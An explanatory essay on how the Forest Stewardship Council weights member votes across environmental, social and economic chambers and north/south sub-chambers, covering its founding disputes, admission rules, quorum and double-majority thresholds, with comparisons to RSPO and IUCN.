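# Chamber Voting in the Forest Stewardship Council, Compared with Members-Only Frontier AI Bodies

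## What the Forest Stewardship Council is and why it divides its votes

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is an international membership organisation that writes rules for responsible forestry. Forest owners and timber companies that choose to follow the rules may put the FSC's label on their wood and paper. Environmental groups, social groups, companies and private individuals can become members, and the members make the final decisions on the rules. They vote in three chambers: environmental, social and economic. Each chamber holds a third of the voting power however many members it has, and splits its third equally between members from richer countries (the "north") and those from less rich ones (the "south").

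The FSC is a standard-setter, an organisation that writes rules which others agree to follow and to let an outsider check. When membership of such a body is open, whoever signs up the most members, or can best afford to send them to meetings, may end up writing the rules. The FSC divides its votes among chambers to address this problem. Its founders agreed on this system only after a bad-tempered argument about whether timber companies should have a vote at all.

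### From a forest to a label

A forest owner who wants to sell to a retailer that asks for FSC wood starts with a standard, a written list of requirements. The standard is based on a short global document, the Principles and Criteria, which covers matters such as land tenure, indigenous peoples' rights, environmental impact and management planning. One criterion bars the pesticides that the World Health Organization puts in its two most hazardous classes. The global document is too general for inspectors to use on its own, so a national group of local companies, campaigners and community representatives adds indicators that fit the country's forests.

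A certification body, an auditing organisation independent of the owner, then visits the forest, checks it against the standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The sawmills and factories that later handle the wood also need certificates for chain of custody, which means the records that trace a plank in a shop back to a certified forest. The label on the final product gives buyers who will never see the forest some basis for judging how it is managed.

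The FSC's original job was to run a voluntary system of accrediting certifiers, as the IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, described it at the time. It does not inspect forests itself. One reason for such a system was the early record of the Rainforest Alliance, a New York NGO. Synnott (2005), in *Some notes on the early years of FSC*, recounts that it had begun certifying in 1990 against three broad criteria of its own, and that some of its early decisions, including its approval of the state plantations on Java, later caused trouble. Timothy Synnott was a tropical forester who drafted several of the FSC's founding documents and became its first executive director in 1994, which makes him the best witness to these years but not a neutral one. In February 1996 he signed the first accreditation contracts, with the Rainforest Alliance and three other certifiers.

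People also fight over the rules for what the label promises. At first, a labelled product had to consist entirely of certified wood. In 1995 Synnott visited a Scottish particleboard factory that bought from hundreds of recycling schemes and thousands of woodlands, and could not have reached 100% for years. After long argument, the FSC's board agreed in 1997 that a product could be up to 75% recycled material, and that up to 30% of the remaining new fibre could come from uncertified forests. The minimum certified content was therefore 70% of 25%, or 17.5%. Some members thought anything under 100% would wreck the label's credibility. The board thought a label that no large factory could use would give forest managers little reason to improve. Most disputes inside the FSC involve the same choice between a stricter rule that fewer companies will adopt and a looser one that more will.

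### Members, Assembly, Board and secretariat

The General Assembly, the meeting of all members, is the FSC's highest authority and normally meets every three years. More than 700 people attended the tenth assembly, in Panama in 2025 (FSC, 2025). According to the FSC, one member must propose a motion and two more must second it before the Assembly considers it.

Between Assemblies the Board of Directors runs the organisation. It has twelve members, four from each chamber, who serve four-year terms (FSC, *Global Governance & Staff*). Directors are elected by chamber but, at least in law, are not its delegates. In a policy paper on roles, FSC (1999) told directors that they could argue for their own side's interests in meetings but had to act for the FSC as a whole when taking formal decisions. Under the same paper, the Assembly would normally confine itself to the statutes, the by-laws, the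 Principles and Criteria, the admission and expulsion of members, Board elections and final appeals in disputes. The Board would decide policy and strategy, and the secretariat, the paid staff under an executive director (now a Director General), would carry out the policy.

The FSC's national groups began as informal committees that raised their own money. Synnott writes that by 1997 some of them wanted to approve national standards, accredit certifiers and admit members themselves. The international body refused to give these powers to groups without assured funding and trained staff, and made them sign contracts instead. The American groups resisted signing until June 1999. So national groups draft the local standards, and the international body has to endorse them.

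### Why the companies came

Planning for the FSC began before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where FSC's *Our History* starts the story. According to Synnott's notes, seventeen people met in San Francisco in April 1991 to plan a body that would watch over certifiers. In March 1992, three months before the summit, 43 people from ten countries met in Washington and elected an interim board. *Our History* is right that governments failed in Rio to agree on a way to stop deforestation, and that businesses, environmentalists and community leaders then created a voluntary scheme of their own. For the people already planning the FSC, Rio probably confirmed that governments would not do the job.

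An earlier failure mattered more. In 1989 Friends of the Earth UK, with Synnott's help, had drafted a proposal to study how to label tropical timber from well-managed forests. The British government took it to the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), in which the producing and consuming countries negotiate. Malaysia objected, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon, and the British delegation deleted every mention of certification and labelling from the stated objectives. Trade law closed another route. Austria's parliament voted in 1992 to make labels compulsory on tropical timber and to raise the tariff on it. Indonesia and Malaysia protested under the world trade agreement of the day, and in 1993 Austria cancelled the tariff increase and made labelling voluntary. (WWF's Austrian branch then talked the government into giving part of the unspent budget to the FSC, which opened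 its first office, in Oaxaca, Mexico, on the strength of it.)

In 1987 Friends of the Earth UK published the *Good Wood Guide*, which sorted hundreds of British retailers by how they dealt in tropical timber. It put most of them, including Harrods and the large home improvement chain B&Q, in the bottom group, as contributors to rainforest destruction. High-street retailers, unlike logging companies, were not used to criticism. Many sellers responded by inventing their own "sustainable" labels, which nobody had reason to believe. In May 1990 B&Q took all such labels off its timber until a single credible one existed. In April 1991 it helped pay for plans for an independent monitoring agency, and that September it adopted a buying policy that relied on certification. In February 1992 a group of British companies working with WWF met for the first time and committed to phasing out, by the end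 of 1995, any wood they could not trace to a well-managed forest.

The pressure then spread to suppliers and governments. When Synnott visited B&Q's suppliers in early 1992, B&Q was the only customer asking where the wood came from, and the suppliers were reluctant to make expensive changes for one client. Their attitude changed as more retailers asked. In April 1992, Malaysia's minister for primary industries denounced the planned FSC as discriminatory, undemocratic and dishonest. But in March 1999 he told Synnott that he welcomed working with the FSC, apparently because Malaysian exporters had told him they needed its certificate in particular.

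Synnott thinks that open threats by NGOs usually backfired, and that patient negotiation by a few people at WWF and Friends of the Earth brought most of this about. He was on the negotiators' side, though, and a company already named on a published blacklist hardly needed an explicit threat to feel pressure. The pressure also varied by country. Certification caught on early in countries that depended on timber imports or exports, such as Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden, and slowly in France, Germany and the United States, which grew much of the timber they used.

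NGOs had bargaining power because they could make a label believable, which companies could not do for themselves. But the NGOs also needed the companies. The *Good Wood Guide* had shown that Friends of the Earth had no criteria for judging whether a forest was well run. Many of the firms that won its seal of approval had simply never sold tropical timber or had stopped selling it, and Friends of the Earth dropped the seal in 1990. A label that worked would need people who knew forestry and supply chains, and many of those people worked for companies.

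### The quarrel in Toronto

NGOs disagreed about whether those people should also have votes. In March 1992 the World Rainforest Movement, a campaigning network, wrote to other NGOs that it had understood certification to be a way of favouring small, community-based timber cutting over large-scale mechanised logging. If so, it said, inviting large-scale loggers was "bizarre in the extreme". Two months later WWF-UK in effect replied that it saw no reason to exclude even large producers, provided that an independent assessor checked them. The two groups had different views of what certification was for. Industrial loggers had no business writing the rules if the aim was to shut them out of the market, but they had to be included if the aim was to change how most of the world's timber is cut.

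The objectors also had a good argument that companies with a vote would have a lasting incentive to make the label easier to get, because carrying it is worth money to them. Rettet den Regenwald, a Hamburg NGO, circulated a paper at the founding assembly predicting the FSC's failure, and warned that at worst the scheme would give the timber industry a "green veneer" while illegal trade and overconsumption continued.

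The assembly opened in Toronto in October 1993. The organisers had chosen the 134 invitees carefully, fearing that an open meeting would be dominated by whichever interest could pay for the most people to travel. Participants from many social and environmental NGOs immediately protested that people with a commercial stake in timber were taking part in the decisions. They objected even to B&Q, whose representative sat on the interim board. Simon Counsell, who had co-written the 1989 labelling proposal with Synnott, led the protesters. The chairman suspended the meeting several times so that groups could confer, and the protest shrank. Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea found that they did not share a blanket opposition to cutting timber in tropical forests, and some social NGOs decided that committed dealers and manufacturers deserved a voice. In the end a small group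 withdrew from the discussion and abstained, but stayed in the hall. Synnott considered this the moment the meeting succeeded, though those who abstained would presumably have disagreed.

There had been a separate dispute over whether the organisation should have voting members. That spring, a lawyer had warned the interim board that a membership body with frequent assemblies would be slow and expensive and would put the balance between interests at risk. The board came to Toronto recommending a foundation instead, with no members and a board that chose its own successors. It soon realised that participants would never approve an organisation in which they would have no say. The entire interim board supported the membership option in the vote, and it passed easily.

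The chambers made that vote possible because they dealt with the lawyer's worry about takeover. If 200 timber firms and 50 NGOs joined with one vote each, the firms would hold 80% of the total. If the statutes instead fix the economic side's share at 25%, the 200 firms split that 25%, just as 20 firms would. Recruiting another hundred firms would only shrink each firm's portion, so membership can stay open without letting any side win by recruiting more members.

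The founders first divided the votes between two chambers, an economic one with 25% of the voting weight and a combined social and environmental one with 75%. Each chamber was divided into north and south. The founders, meeting in Toronto, let companies in but made sure that they could not win a vote on their own. Synnott calls the arrangement arbitrary and doubts that anyone thought it perfect or permanent.

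### From two chambers to three

Synnott writes that the weights evened out, as he had expected they would once members came to trust the organisation, but he gives no date and does not name who proposed the change. The change most likely came at the General Assembly of June 1996. FSC's 1999 policy paper used by-laws revised to carry out that Assembly's decisions, and it refers to six sub-chambers, the northern and southern halves of three chambers. The paper also drew on the 1995 by-laws, so the change may have come slightly earlier, but the three chambers were in place by May 1999.

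The reasons have to be pieced together. Before Toronto, the interim board had sponsored consultations in about ten countries. Jamison Ervin, who coordinated them, reported one widespread conclusion that environmental, economic and social considerations should count equally in defining good forestry. Three equal chambers fitted that conclusion better than a 75–25 split. There was also a practical motive. By the mid-1990s the FSC needed large manufacturers as well as sympathetic retailers, and it would have been awkward to ask them to rebuild their supply chains around rules on which they had a quarter of the votes. This is inference, but it is consistent with the board's reasoning about the 100% rule at about the same time.

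The companies' share of the vote rose by about eight percentage points, but the change may have mattered more to the social groups. In a combined chamber, environmental organisations could outvote trade unions and indigenous peoples' organisations. A separate chamber guaranteed the social groups a third of the vote.

People who have watched the system disagree about its merits. The 1996 Assembly came close to what Synnott calls a meltdown. Observers from the accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand, who were there to gather ideas for the Marine Stewardship Council, a similar scheme for fish, recommended that the new scheme have no voting members. Synnott judges that membership gave the FSC a credibility no other forestry scheme could match and improved its decisions. More recently, the campaign group Earthsight accused the economic side of blocking reforms that the organisation badly needed, in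 *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali*.

This disagreement raises two questions that the record can help answer. The first is whether the chambers gave NGOs influence, meaning that rules or forestry practice changed in ways they otherwise would not have. NGOs could hold two thirds of the votes and still lack influence if every proposal were watered down before it reached the floor. The second is whether the chambers caused deadlock, a lasting failure to decide something that most members want decided. A slow decision is not necessarily a deadlock. Members took from 1996 until January 1999, and many drafts, to replace a badly drafted principle on natural forests, but a working group with two members from each sub-chamber finally settled the text in three days.

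## Deciding who may join and in which chamber

Giving social groups a third of the vote protects them only if the members of the social chamber really are social groups. A timber company that could place a few friendly organisations there would gain votes in a chamber meant to balance it, without breaking any voting rule. Much of the protection therefore depends on decisions about who may join and which chamber each member goes into.

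### Who may join

The current rules are in FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the French text of the constitution as members amended it in October 2025. Organisations and individuals can join. An organisation names one person to speak and vote for it, and that person cannot represent a second organisation or be a member in their own right. The individuals in a sub-chamber together hold at most a tenth of its vote. Without a cap, a company could easily pack a chamber with sympathetic individuals, who are easier to find than sympathetic NGOs. People who work for the FSC or its national partners cannot be members.

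Governments are harder to place because the FSC is supposed to be independent of them, yet states own forests and sell timber. The plantations on Java that caused trouble for the Rainforest Alliance were state-owned. A state-owned or state-controlled body may join on conditions that the Board sets, but it must sit in the economic chamber and cannot have a seat on the Board. The same two restrictions apply to certification bodies and trade associations. Certifiers are presumably restricted because they earn their living by auditing against rules that the Board oversees.

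Fees depend on a member's location, type and size. According to FSC's *Membership Payment*, an individual pays $100 a year in the north and $38 in the south, and a small non-profit organisation pays $150 or $75. Northern companies pay from $200 for the smallest to $10,000 for those with a turnover above $2 billion. Most southern organisations pay half the northern rate, though the discount shrinks to a quarter for the largest companies. A higher fee buys no extra votes, so a retailer paying $10,000 has the same voting power as a sawmill paying $200 in the same sub-chamber. The low rates let poor organisations join, but they also mean that cost will not stop anyone who wants to fill a chamber with small groups, since ten small northern NGOs would cost $1,500 a year.

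Applicants choose their own chamber, according to the FSC's membership page. Each then needs letters of support from two existing members, at least one from that chamber and preferably from the same sub-chamber. Non-profits must prove their status and disclose their funding. Applicants to the economic chamber must describe their business, give details of their forests or wood sources, and name their directors and parent company. The Board considers whether the organisation is genuine, whether anyone has a serious grievance against it, and whether it sincerely supports the FSC. If satisfied, the Board admits the applicant provisionally and publishes the application. Members then have six months to object, and an objection needs written evidence and the backing of at least two members. The General Assembly votes on disputed cases and confirms the rest.

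The letters leave the first check to people who know the field, who will probably recognise a front organisation sooner than the Board would. But these people also have a reason to write few letters, because each newcomer dilutes the votes of everyone in its sub-chamber.

The test of sincere support is more troubling. It keeps out applicants who want to sabotage FSC, but it might also exclude campaign groups that object to certifying industrial logging, as some did in Toronto. The Board's voting rule gives only limited protection. Under FSC's *Statutes* (2014), when directors cannot reach consensus, a decision needs at least seven votes, including two from each chamber. The four directors from one chamber cannot admit an ally by themselves, but any three of them can keep an applicant out.

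### Telling north from south

The statutes set no income threshold. They let the Board choose a set of international criteria and give the United Nations and World Bank classifications as examples. The secretariat supplies the resulting list of countries on request. The Board can therefore change the list without a vote of the members, even though the list determines who shares each half of a chamber's vote. In doubtful cases the Board also decides where a member belongs, and it must consider factors including an individual's nationality or the place where an organisation was incorporated.

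FSC's *Requirement checklist* (2024) also ties an organisation's fee to its country of legal registration. Place of incorporation is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to who controls a member. A northern paper company could in principle apply through a southern subsidiary, and a northern NGO through a southern office. The words "among other things" let the Board look further. It can draw on the list of directors and their affiliations that every organisation must provide, and on the name of the parent company, which economic applicants must also give. One of the first questions in judging whether the southern half of a chamber is really southern would be how often the Board uses this information to overrule a registration.

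### Thin sub-chambers

Around 2020 the FSC had 1,158 members in 89 countries, according to FSC's *UK members*, an average of 193 for each of the six sub-chambers. The figure comes without a breakdown by chamber or by north and south. That breakdown matters far more than the total for judging the system, because each sub-chamber holds a sixth of the vote however few members it has. If one had 20 organisations and another had 200, each organisation in the smaller would have ten times the voting weight of each in the larger.

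A motion needs a majority in every chamber, and each sub-chamber holds half of its chamber's vote, so members who control a whole sub-chamber can stop almost any motion. This is partly the point of the design, but it becomes a problem when a sub-chamber is so small that a handful of members can speak for it. A few phone calls would be enough to organize a dozen active members, but a sub-chamber of 200 would require a broad movement. A small sub-chamber is therefore where an outsider could most easily gain a veto, and where one wrongly assigned member does the most damage.

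A chamber can have few members in a single country, even a rich one where certification caught on early. The British entries list eleven members in the environmental chamber, five of them individuals, and seven in the social chamber, four of them individuals. One of the three British organisations in the social chamber is the National Trust, a charity that owns woodland, protects nature and opens its land to walkers. It could have made a reasonable case for joining any of the three chambers.

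### Members in the wrong chamber

An applicant's main interest determines its chamber. The economic chamber takes those whose interest in forestry or forest products is mainly commercial, including manufacturers, retailers, consulting firms and researchers who study the timber trade. The social chamber takes individuals and non-profits whose main purpose is socially beneficial forestry, such as trade unions, development NGOs and groups that promote forest recreation. The environmental chamber takes individuals and non-profits whose main purpose is to protect nature. A company therefore cannot join the social or environmental chamber under its own name, but individuals and non-profits are harder to place.

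A forester might advise a pulp company one year and a conservation charity the next. The 2014 statutes grouped employees and consultants with the kinds of organisation they worked for, which would have put this forester in two chambers. The current text adds that a person's main interest must also fit the chamber. This helps to settle the forester's case, but the Board cannot check a main interest as easily as a client list. Academics pose the same difficulty, and an older FSC page on the chambers left it to the Board to place individuals and research, academic and technical institutions.

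A group that depends on company money is harder still to place. If its stated purpose is conservation and it is legally a non-profit, it meets the basic criteria for the environmental chamber. The Board will see its accounts, but the statutes do not limit how much of its income may come from the timber industry. A strict limit might force the many respectable conservation groups that take corporate donations to choose between the donation and the vote.

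The most useful sign that a member is in the wrong chamber would be that it regularly votes with the economic chamber and against most of its own chamber. There can be innocent reasons for this, such as a trade union siding with a sawmill where its members work. Other signs worth checking are an NGO with a single corporate funder and a small group of members who keep signing each other's letters of support. Outsiders can do little of this checking, because the FSC's public lists of motions give outcomes without individual votes, and only members can see the full details.

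### Two attempts at better sorting

The 2014 statutes gave the Board the final say in doubtful cases but no guidance on how to decide them. Members have tried at least twice since to improve on this, which suggests a fair number of them thought some assignments were wrong.

The earlier attempt was Motion 35/2021, a statutory motion to revise the membership criteria for chamber allocation. It is not among the passed motions in FSC's *Motions Outcome*, the record of the Assembly that met online in 2021 and in person in 2022, or on FSC's list of failed motions. Nor is it among the twelve motions in the results that FSC (2022) published for the online session. Most likely its proposers withdrew it or the Assembly never reached it.

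Members passed Motion 03/2025, on criteria for a protocol to assign new members to the three chambers, in Panama in October 2025. The statutes had left doubtful cases to the Board's judgement alone, but as amended that month they require the Board to have a written protocol based on three guidelines. An applicant must show that it conforms to the FSC's mission, has an interest and expertise in the chamber's field, and will contribute to the chamber's goals. The amendment almost certainly came from the motion, because its wording closely matches the motion's title.

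This is an improvement, mainly because a rejected applicant, or a member who suspects another, can now cite a written text. The guideline on expertise should also make it harder to set up a shell organisation a few months before an Assembly. But none of the three guidelines concerns money. A well-staffed conservation group that depends on a paper company for funding could meet all of them, so whether the protocol catches such a group depends on the detail the Board writes into it. The motion's title also refers only to new members. Existing members have to report changes that might affect their chamber, but a member who has been in the wrong chamber since joining has no change to report.

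### Indigenous Peoples and the fourth chamber

Better criteria cannot help a group whose interests do not divide in the way the chambers do. Principle 3 of the FSC's Principles and Criteria gives Indigenous Peoples particular protection by requiring forest managers to identify and uphold their legal and customary rights over land and resources. Indigenous organisations, however, have no chamber of their own. The statutes describe the social chamber as the home of "social and Indigenous organisations", but they assign Indigenous organisations to chambers by purpose, with commercial ones in the economic chamber, socially oriented ones in the social chamber and environmentally oriented ones in the environmental chamber.

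Choosing a main interest is awkward for a community like Ixtlán de Juárez, in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. Alina Liviet Santiago described the community at a session of the 2025 Assembly, according to the FSC's write-up. It earns money from its forest and either shares the profits among its people or reinvests them in the forest. Its own assembly has to balance environmental, social and economic concerns equally, much as the FSC does. To join a chamber, the community has to pick one of three concerns that it deliberately keeps together. Whichever it picks, it becomes a small part of a chamber made up mostly of companies, unions or conservation groups.

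Santiago chairs the FSC's existing remedy, the Permanent Indigenous Peoples Committee. Its members represent regions including Africa, Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania, and range from the Sámi of the Arctic to First Nations in Canada and communities in India. The committee gives Indigenous Peoples a standing voice across the whole organisation, which no chamber does. But the committee itself has no vote in the General Assembly, because the three chambers hold all the votes. At the same session, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, who chairs the FSC Indigenous Foundation, called for stronger Indigenous membership "not as charity, but as justice".

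Motion 05/2025 proposed to go much further and establish a fourth, Indigenous chamber. Its text seems to have been unsettled until very late. Members had approved the Assembly's rules of procedure in an electronic ballot that closed on 15 October, eleven days before the meeting opened, and those rules did not allow new motions during the week. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) then proposed a single exception, subject to members' approval, for the motion on the Indigenous chamber.

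A companion document, FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.3 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025), covered rewriting existing motions. The proposer and seconders would need signatures from ten members of each chamber, all present in Panama, by 10 p.m. on the Monday. They would then have two days, until 10 p.m. on the Wednesday, to submit the new text, even if it redesigned the FSC's constitution. Staff would have to analyse whether the new text was feasible.

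The motion appears to have failed. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 motions, and the FSC reports that members voted on 36 of them. Motion 05 is not on the FSC's lists of the six motions that were not voted on or the sixteen that passed, which leaves it among the twenty that members voted down. The amended statutes also still have three chambers.

The public results do not show who voted against the proposed Indigenous chamber, or why, but members of any chamber might have had reasons to hesitate. If four chambers had equal shares, each existing chamber would drop from a third of the vote to a quarter. The companies would return to the 25% they had in Toronto, and the combined share of the social and environmental chambers would fall from two thirds to half. If the rule requiring a majority in every chamber stayed as it is, a fourth group would also have a veto. An Indigenous chamber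 split into northern and southern halves might well have few members in each sub-chamber from the start. Someone would have to decide which applicants count as Indigenous, and Indigenous forest businesses now in the economic chamber would have to move or explain why they should not.

Supporters had good replies to some of this. The other three groups already have a veto, and people whose land the rules govern arguably have a better claim to one than furniture retailers do. The dilution would also not affect everyone equally. An Indigenous organisation in the social chamber now shares that chamber's vote with trade unions and development NGOs, so it would gain a great deal of voting weight, while its allies there would lose some. The main obstacle may have been procedural, since a new chamber needs a majority in each existing one and any group that would lose voting power can therefore block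 the change. The FSC did go from two chambers to three, but it was a much younger organisation then.

After the Panama meeting, the FSC said it would give each successful motion a dedicated team and a work plan. That covers Motion 37/2025, on making certification easier for Indigenous Peoples, but not the failed motion for a fourth chamber. The statutes published in February 2026 keep the three-way division of Indigenous organisations. Supporters of a fourth chamber can try again at the next ordinary Assembly, due by late 2028. They could also call an earlier meeting if they had 5% of the total voting power, which is less than a third of what a single sub-chamber holds.

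## Weighting and counting the votes

That 5% is a share of voting power, not of members. Every FSC member casts one vote, but its weight depends on the member's chamber and sub-chamber and on whether the member is an organisation or an individual. A few members with heavily weighted votes can therefore hold 5% together, and a slightly larger group can block a motion that most members support.

### What one vote is worth

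Each sub-chamber holds one sixth of the total vote, which its members share equally, except that individual members together may hold no more than 10% of the sub-chamber's share.

FSC's documents describe the 10% figure for individuals' votes in two ways. The 2014 English statutes and the Spanish text of the current statutes (FSC 2026) set it as a limit, while a page from FSC's American office describes a fixed split of 10% for individuals and 90% for organisations. The two rules give the same result when individuals make up more than a tenth of a sub-chamber, but differ when they make up less. In a sub-chamber of 19 organisations and one individual, a limit would leave each member with 5% of the vote, while a fixed split would give the individual 10% and each organisation about 4.7%. The statutes outrank a web page, so the 10% is most likely a limit rather than a guaranteed share.

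Members had a chance to change this in Panama. FSC lists Motion 01/2025 as a proposal to adjust the voting percentages of individual and organisational members, but the title does not state the direction. FSC (2025) does not include it among the motions that passed, and the 10% is still in the amended statutes. Members probably voted the motion down rather than running out of time for it, because changing the 10% would take a statutory motion and the Assembly deals with those first.

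Suppose a body with the FSC's rules has 187 members and 600 points of voting power. Each chamber then holds 200 points and each sub-chamber 100. Organisations share 90 of a sub-chamber's points and individuals share the other 10.

| Sub-chamber | Organisations | Points each | Individuals | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic north | 45 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Economic south | 15 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
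| Social north | 18 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Social south | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Environmental north | 30 | 3 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Environmental south | 9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A southern conservation group's vote has five times the weight of a northern company's and twenty times that of an individual northern conservationist's. Calling an Assembly requires signatures from members who together hold 30 points, such as three southern conservation groups or fifteen northern companies.

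The FSC does not use these weights at every step. Under FSC's Rules of Procedure for the 2025 Assembly, members ranked the policy motions in a survey beforehand, and every response counted the same. The ranking set the order of debate, and any motion the Assembly did not reach lapsed. In the invented body, the economic chamber has 75 of the 187 members, so it would have 40% of the say over the order but only a third of the vote on the motions. A rough count of raised cards or their electronic equivalent also decides whether to cut a debate short.

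### What a motion needs to pass

Voting first requires a quorum of more than 50% of the voting power in each of the three chambers. Only paid-up members count, and a member more than five months behind with its fee loses its rights in the Assembly until it pays. The Spanish statutes instead define the quorum as at least half of the members of each chamber, which could change whether there is a quorum. In the invented social chamber, for example, ten southern groups and three northern ones have 105 of the 200 points, which is a quorum by weight, but they are only 13 of 48 members. The count almost certainly goes by weight, because the 2025 Rules use voting power and, under FSC's statutes, the English version prevails when translations differ.

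The motion then has to meet a double threshold of a simple majority of the votes in every chamber and two thirds of all voting power cast. Abstentions count toward the quorum but are excluded from both calculations. Under the statutes, the Assembly should aim for consensus, which the Rules define as "the absence of sustained opposition". The Rules treat any motion that meets the double threshold as meeting this definition, so a motion can have consensus even when 49% of a chamber has voted against it.

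Since the chambers weigh the same, the overall result is the average of the three chamber results. The double threshold is then simple arithmetic: each chamber's yes percentage must be above 50, and the three percentages must add up to at least 200. Here are three motions in the invented body, with everyone voting:

| Motion | Economic yes | Social yes | Environmental yes | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
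| A | 90 points (45%) | 200 points (100%) | 180 points (90%) | 78.3% | Fails |
| B | 110 points (55%) | 140 points (70%) | 120 points (60%) | 61.7% | Fails |
| C | 104 points (52%) | 160 points (80%) | 150 points (75%) | 69.0% | Passes |

Motion A has the support of 133 of the 187 members. All the social members vote for it, as do all the environmental members except two southern groups. In the economic chamber, seven northern companies, eleven southern companies and the five southern individuals vote for it, but their combined votes come to only 90 points out of 200, and the motion fails because of that chamber alone. A motion could fail with as much as 83.3% of the total vote if two chambers supported it unanimously and the third split evenly.

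Motion B has a majority in every chamber but fails because its percentages add up to 185, short of the 200 required. The two-thirds test therefore matters most for motions with lukewarm support in every chamber. A motion that narrowly wins one chamber needs strong support in the other two. Motion C has 52% in the economic chamber, so the other two have to average at least 74%.

A vote at the 2017 Assembly in Vancouver illustrates both tests. According to FSC's report on that Assembly's motions, Statutory Motion 2 won 87.93% of the social vote, 58.26% of the environmental vote and 47.28% of the economic vote. It failed for lack of an economic majority, but a bare majority there would not have been enough. The three percentages had to total at least 200, which required at least 53.81% of the economic vote.

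A motion can also pass these tests despite heavy opposition in one chamber. *Progress Report 2013 Q2*, which tracks the FSC's responses to its critics' complaints, records that 40% of the environmental chamber voted against the revised Principles and Criteria, but members still adopted them. Since at most 60% of the environmental chamber voted in favor, support in the other two chambers must have averaged at least 70% for the motion to pass.

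### How few members can block one

Members with half of a chamber's voting power can block any motion, because it then cannot get a majority in that chamber. Each chamber holds a third of the total vote, so opponents who are all in one chamber need only a sixth of the total (16.7%). Opponents spread evenly over the three chambers need just over a third of the total to keep the motion below two thirds.

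Very few members can hold that 16.7%. In the invented body, the ten southern social groups have 90 points and any two northern social groups have another 10. Together, those twelve of the 187 members can block any motion. If each member had an equal vote and a simple majority were enough to pass a motion, blocking one would take 94 members.

A whole sub-chamber can also block a motion, but only narrowly. If every southern member of a chamber votes no and every northern member votes yes, the chamber stands at exactly 50%, which is not a majority. If one southern member switches to yes, the motion gets its majority in that chamber. In practice the northern members will seldom be unanimous either, and each northern no vote offsets a southern yes vote of the same weight.

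All of this assumes that everybody votes. When some members do not, the FSC has to rescale the weights, because the statutes base voting power on the votes actually cast. For Statutory Motion 2 in 2017, the FSC reported an overall result of 64.49%, which is exactly the average of the three chamber percentages. If the FSC had added up the weight cast in each chamber, the figures would match only if turnout had been the same in all three. Each chamber evidently keeps its full third of the weight however many of its members vote.

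Giving each chamber a third of the vote, whatever its turnout, can decide a motion. Suppose each chamber has 200 points, and the economic chamber votes 55% in favour and the environmental chamber 60%, both at full turnout. The social chamber casts only 110 of its points, 99 of them (90%) in favour. The motion passes at 68.3% with equal chamber weights, but fails at 64.5% on a plain sum of the points cast. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments as well as NGOs, faces a similar problem when it adds up the votes of three kinds of government member. IUCN (2021) describes a formula that keeps the ratio between them at 3:1:1 no matter how many in each group vote.

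It is less clear how the FSC counts votes when the north of a chamber turns out and the south does not. The statutes require it to observe the chamber weights "at all times", and the same clause that sets those weights gives north and south half each, so the FSC probably keeps the halves equal as well. If it does, low turnout can give a few voters a great deal of power. Suppose all the northern social members vote yes and only one southern social group votes. Together they have 109 of the chamber's 200 points, which is enough for a quorum. If the southern group votes no, its vote counts for the entire southern half, the chamber stands at 50%, and one member out of 187 has blocked the motion. If the FSC rescales only by chamber, the same ballots give 91.7% in favour. The published percentages are not broken down by sub-chamber, so outsiders cannot tell which method the FSC uses.

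Abstaining has a similar effect, since it leaves the decision to those who vote. Motion A would have passed if the four southern companies that opposed it had abstained. All the votes cast in the southern half of the economic chamber would then have been in favour, along with 14% of those in the northern half. Support in the chamber would have been 57% if the FSC keeps the halves equal, and 51.1% if it rescales only by chamber. A company that dislikes a motion but does not want the blame for defeating it therefore has good reason to abstain. The statutes also oblige members to abstain when their interests conflict with the FSC's. The FSC presumably reads this narrowly, because a broad reading would keep much of the economic chamber out of any vote on the cost of certification.

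Members can delay a motion by boycotting the vote, but to stop it they have to vote against it. If one whole sub-chamber boycotts, the other sub-chamber has exactly 50% of the chamber's voting power, just short of a quorum. FSC can then extend the voting. At the 2022 Assembly, it kept each vote open for 30 minutes and added 16 hours if there was no quorum by then. If a meeting still fails to reach a quorum, the statutes require a postal or electronic ballot within two months, and no quorum applies to that ballot.

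Proxies help members reach a quorum but also concentrate votes. A member can carry the votes of up to five organisations and any number of individuals, from any chamber, if each has signed a letter before two witnesses. Individuals together hold at most 10% of the total vote, which limits the risk from having no cap on their proxies. The allowance of five organisations matters more when a sub-chamber is small. In the invented body, the delegates of two southern conservation groups could carry the proxies of the other seven and of the five individuals. Those two people would hold half of the environmental chamber's vote, enough for a veto. Remote voting, which the FSC allowed in 2022 and 2025, should reduce members' reliance on proxies.

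### Other ways of counting

A rule that lets twelve members out of 187 stop a motion seems easier to defend when compared with the alternatives. The simplest comparison assumes that all members of a chamber vote the same way. The three chambers can then vote yes or no in eight possible combinations.

| Design | Combinations that pass | Who can pass a motion |
|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote, simple majority | 4 of 8 | Any two chambers |
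| The same after 100 more companies join | 4 of 8 | The companies alone |
| 75/25 scheme, simple majority | 4 of 8 | Any two groups |
| 75/25 scheme, two-thirds majority | 2 of 8 | Social and environmental groups together |
| Any two chambers out of three | 4 of 8 | Any two chambers |
| Present FSC rule | 1 of 8 | All three chambers together |

The first two rows use the invented membership of 75 economic, 48 social and 64 environmental members. Any two of these groups have a majority of the 187. If another hundred companies join, the economic side has 175 of 287 members, a majority on its own. The number of passing combinations stays the same, but every one now depends on the economic bloc. The number of passing combinations therefore measures how easily a body can act, but not who controls it.

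The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a certification body whose members include growers, retailers and NGOs, has adopted resolutions on a plain count of votes. RSPO's *General Assembly 9-6D* records that members approved a resolution on applying and reporting against its principles by 101 votes to 100, with three abstentions. That 50.2% overall would have fallen well short of what the FSC requires. RSPO's *General Assembly 8-6D* records that, at the previous assembly, members rejected by 211 votes to 130 a proposal to require every constituency to be present for a quorum. Unilever and Sawit Watch, an Indonesian NGO, had jointly proposed it, so support for protecting each group's presence did not come only from the weaker side.

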